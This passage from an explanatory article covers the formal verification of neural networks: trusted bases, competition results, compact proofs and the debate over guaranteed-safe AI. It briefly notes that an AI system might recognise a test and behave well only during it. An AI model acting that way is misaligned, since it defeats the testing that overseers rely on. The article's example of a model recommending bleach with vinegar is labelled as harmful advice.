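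George and colleagues follow a similar principle in TorchLean. External verifiers can supply bounds for a network, but Lean accepts them only after checking them against its own definition of the graph.

### Reading the axioms and the statement

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions, but a person has to decide whether those are the right ones. Suppose a robustness theorem in Lean sets the permitted distance to 1/10 but gives it the type of natural numbers. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so the distance is 0. The theorem is then easy to prove, but it means only that a picture receives the same class as itself.

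False axioms are more dangerous because anything can be proved from them. For example, an axiom stating that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its largest entry is false, since the 2 × 2 matrix of ones has spectral norm 2, but it might look plausible in a long file.

Careful reading matters most when an AI system wrote the proof, because a person may not have followed the argument. In one such case, which Murray describes in detail, Claude Code and ChatGPT helped develop the main ideas, the Rocq proofs, the Python certifier, the experiments and the text. Murray directed the work and audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. The development adds only standard facts about spectral norms as axioms, and an appendix lists them in full.

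Dividing the work this way is sensible because Rocq checks every proof step and Murray checks what Rocq cannot. This arrangement does not cover the Python certifier, which is unverified.

### A checklist for the trusted base

Anyone who relies on a numerical proof about a deployed network can work through these steps:

1. *Arithmetic.* Write down the number formats, rounding rule, accumulator widths and reduction order, and check that compiler settings such as fast-math or excess precision do not override them.
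2. *Export.* Record the operator version, and compare the original network with the exported one on the same inputs.
3. *Rewrites and kernels.* For each proof, note whether it covers real numbers or exact bits, and which tensor shapes.
4. *Software versions.* Record the library, compiler, assembler and driver, and repeat the checks when any of them changes.
5. *Chip.* Name the model, say whether its rounding rule comes from documentation or from probing, and decide how the system will detect silent errors.
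6. *Solver.* Ask for a log and check it in exact arithmetic.
7. *Proof checker.* Use current versions of at least two kernels that do not share code, and keep untrusted code out of the process that checks the proof.
8. *Axioms.* List every axiom the proof uses and read each one.
9. *Statement.* Read the theorem together with its definitions, and try it on a small network that should fail.
10. *Unverified programs.* List every program that supplies a number to the certificate without a proof of its own.

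## Judging what a numerical proof leaves out

Suppose someone asks a language model to say in one sentence whether a mixture of bleach and vinegar is good for cleaning a bath. The model replies, "Yes, equal parts work best. Open a window afterwards." The mixture releases chlorine, a toxic gas.

Suppose this reply has every guarantee from the earlier sections. The program halts, all its scores are finite, and repeating the request with the same declared inputs gives the same words. The compiler and the chip preserve the specified arithmetic. At every token, the gap between the two highest scores is more than twice the deviation bound, so the network would have produced the same tokens in real arithmetic, and therefore the same bad advice.

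A numerical proof doesn't establish whether the reply is true, whether it is harmful or whether it follows the instruction, because each of these depends on something outside the computation. The reply's truth depends on chemistry, and its harm depends on who reads it and what they do. Whether it follows the instruction depends on what the user asked for, which was one sentence. A network with different weights could warn the user about the gas and satisfy the same numerical theorems.

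Proving a theorem about a network's behaviour requires a formal statement of the property, a set of inputs that includes the ones people send, a model of everything outside the network that the property involves, and enough computing time.

### Stating the property

Whether a reply is one sentence long is almost a formal property, because a program can count full stops, although a simple count would get "Dr. Smith" wrong. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a reply is harmless. A developer could train a classifier to detect harmful replies and try to prove that it never flags the model's replies. That claim would be precise, but the classifier may be wrong about which replies are harmful.

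*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeNLP benchmark, which puts questions about language into a provable form. One of its two datasets concerns users who ask whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's creators take a sentence, generate variants with the same meaning, and convert each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They draw the smallest box that contains all the lists. The property to be proved is that a small network assigns every point in the box to the right class.

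A verifier can decide this property, but the box only approximates the sentence's meaning. It may exclude paraphrases that nobody generated and include many points that don't correspond to any sentence. At the 2026 competition, the best tools proved the property for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and refuted it for the other 662. A refutation may rest on a point that no user could produce by typing.

### Inputs and surroundings that the proof does not cover

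A robustness proof for a picture of a dog might allow each pixel to change by up to 0.1. Turning the picture by a few degrees can change the pixels along the dog's outline by much more, so the proof does not cover the turned picture. The network may still classify it correctly, but showing this requires separate evidence.

A proof can also depend on a model of the world. Another competition benchmark tests whether a neural controller keeps a small drone stable. It represents the drone's motion with a second neural network, trained to approximate the equations of flight. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved stability properties in 68 cases and refuted them in 12. The 68 proofs apply to a drone that moves exactly as the second network predicts. They remain valid as theorems if a gust of wind or a worn propeller changes the motion, but they no longer describe the drone.

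A deployed language model also has surroundings, which may include search results it reads, other programs it calls and a filter on its replies. A proof that the bleach reply is harmless would also have to model household chemistry and the person handling the bottles.

### The cost of covering every input

A computer can in principle decide any checkable property of a fixed network with a limited input length, because the number of possible inputs is finite and a program can run the network on each one and check the result. In practice, there are too many inputs to do this. There are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible 8-bit greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and 10^5000 possible sequences of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A machine that had checked 10^18 inputs every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

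Choosing the tests carefully does not solve this problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that sees only inputs and outputs must, in the worst case, try every input, because any input it skips could be the only one that fails. To do better, the verifier has to use the structure of the network or of the input set. The paper recommends input sets with a short formal description, such as all strings that match a given pattern.

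The same paper argues against relying on a global Lipschitz bound for language models, although such bounds work well for Murray's image classifiers. The bound measures distances between lists of numbers, not between texts, and it becomes looser with every layer. Forcing the bound to be small would also stop attention from focusing sharply on a few tokens.

Looking inside the network helps, but the problem is still NP-hard, as it is for already quantised networks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, so a network they fail to prove safe may still be safe.

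### What verifiers have proved about behaviour

Small control networks are the best case for formal verification, because they have few inputs and engineers can state what they want. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system is the standard example. Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers about the two aircraft and returns a score for each of five turn advisories. A property specifies a region of inputs and limits the scores there. For instance, it might rule out advising a left turn when the other aircraft is close on the left.

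When researchers first posed the ten standard ACAS Xu properties, verification took between seconds and days, and some cases never finished. The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and each of the others on one, which makes 186 cases. In 2026, three tools decided every case, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. These answers are exact over the whole input region, apart from the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic.

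The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on ACAS Xu and six other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Not correctly decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Drone stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
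| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its 18 cases allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are much smaller, with only two or three layers, and their creators replaced a normalisation step that is hard to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 cases undecided. The transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. None of the networks in the table generates text.

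α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. That percentage depends heavily on which problems the organisers include, since safeNLP alone supplies almost a third of the cases. The competition scored 30 benchmarks in 2026, up from 25 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

Certified accuracy gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost by requiring a guarantee. One CIFAR-10 network, trained to be easy to verify, classifies 83.54% of test images correctly. If each pixel can change by up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN can prove that the network still classifies 66.04% correctly. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.19% and 35.49%.

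### How far to trust a competition verdict

The competition checks refutations more thoroughly than proofs. A tool that refutes a property must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 10^−4, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this rule makes borderline cases reproducible but still dependent on the implementation.

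The organisers accept a tool's claim that a property holds, without requiring evidence, unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, 77 more than the overall winner. The benchmark's creators had removed most images with easily found counterexamples, and warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Its 200 claims may all be correct, but its perfect score is not good evidence that they are.

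Eight of the 13 tools received at least one such penalty in the main track. α,β-CROWN received one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would let others test claims like ACT's directly.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

Most competition problems concern a small region of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all its inputs. It shortens the proofs by using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned.

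The paper's networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each is a transformer with one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters, calculated from the reported dimensions. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough for a computer to check them all. The 151 trained networks had an average accuracy of 99.92%.

Gross and colleagues found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy the number that receives the most. A proof can therefore skip most inputs. The researchers prove that such a network answers an input correctly if it is correct on certain simpler sequences, which keep the input's largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number from it. Shorter proofs treat parts of the calculation separately and assume the worst case for each.

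| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Bound parts of the calculation separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from variations | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because of a problem familiar from interval arithmetic. Suppose a proof requires the minimum of −y + (y + z/100), where y and z lie between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0, but minimising the two terms separately gives −1, because the first minimum uses y = 1 and the second uses y = 0. Moving the second term's average over z, y + 0.005, into the first term fixes this. The first term is then always 0.005 and the second is at least −0.005, so minimising them separately gives the correct minimum of 0.

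The shortest proofs have the same problem as worst-case rounding bounds. Replacing several matrices with simple approximations introduces a small error in each. If the proof assumes that these errors combine in the worst possible way, its estimate of the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound becomes useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

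This is a proof of behaviour, but it relies on a complete specification, "return the largest number", and no such specification exists for good advice. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies formal bounds to GPT-2, a much larger model with 124 million parameters. It certifies how attention, part of the model's internal workings, behaves in each of the first two layers near five sample inputs. It does not certify the text the model writes.

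### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want proof to be the basis of AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within that model. The guarantee can be a limit on risk, such as a maximum probability that someone will use a DNA-making machine to cause harm.

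In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make the stronger claim that proof is the only route to controllable artificial general intelligence, because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. Under their proposal, hardware would run an AI program only if it came with a proof of safety, and DNA machines and drones would have similar restrictions.

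The best argument for this programme is that testing works poorly against an intelligent opponent. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and that an AI system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. A proof that covers every input avoids both problems.

Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a demonstration in which an automated method analyzes a network that has learned to add and writes the algorithm it finds as a Python program. The researchers then use Dafny, a language for verified programming, to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly. The proof covers only the extracted program, so trusting the network as well would require a proof that the two always agree, though one could run the program instead. Tegmark calls this a toy example, but concludes that the law should ban artificial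 general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as it bans the sale of drugs without them.

The main objection is that proofs apply to mathematical models, and nobody has adequate models of the worst threats. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal property checking on part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The method checked every state of the digital design but could not rule out a defective transistor or guarantee a safe landing. Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A proof that a new virus is harmless would need a reliable model of its effects on human bodies over years.

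In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one formal verification proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also argues that building only verified tools, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive.

Supporters of formal methods accept that they are not yet widely used, and that this is some evidence of serious obstacles. But they expect this to change because AI will create more powerful adversaries and become much better at mathematics.

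The 2026 competition gives this reply some support. Two researchers built the runner-up, a verifier called Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It decided 3,108 of the 3,373 cases in the main track without a penalty. Evidently, AI can make verification tools much less work to build. AI models have also found faults in Lean's kernel, which shows that they can help attackers too.

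Tools that make verification easier do not supply a missing specification or a model of human biology. The programme's goals look realistic for software, chips and arithmetic, where the model can match the object closely. The critics have the stronger case, at least in the near term, on harm that occurs through effects on human bodies or beliefs. Their objection is also stronger against Tegmark and Omohundro's absolute guarantees than against a modest bound on risk, although that bound is only as reliable as the world model behind it.

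### How to read a claim of formal verification

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot is "formally verified". Four questions establish what that means.

1. *Which object?* The proof may concern the real-arithmetic network, the specified network or the deployed one. It may also cover only a filter in front of the model. George and colleagues note that a certificate for the wrong attention mask or padding rule is still a valid certificate, but for a different computation.
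2. *Which inputs?* Find out whether the proof covers a list of examples, a region around each example or every permitted input. Then check whether ordinary requests belong to that set.
3. *Which property?* Read the formal statement and look for a useless system that would satisfy it. A chatbot that always returns an empty reply never gives dangerous advice.
4. *Which trusted base?* Besides the compiler, the chip and the proof checker, this includes any model of the world.

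If the company's evidence were a safeNLP result, it would cover a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. The proof would establish that the classifier assigns the right class to every point in boxes drawn around lists of numbers that represent sentences. The trusted base would include the verifier, the program that generated the paraphrases and the model that turned sentences into numbers. Such a result could help show that the chatbot notices when someone asks whether it is a robot, but not that it answers truthfully.
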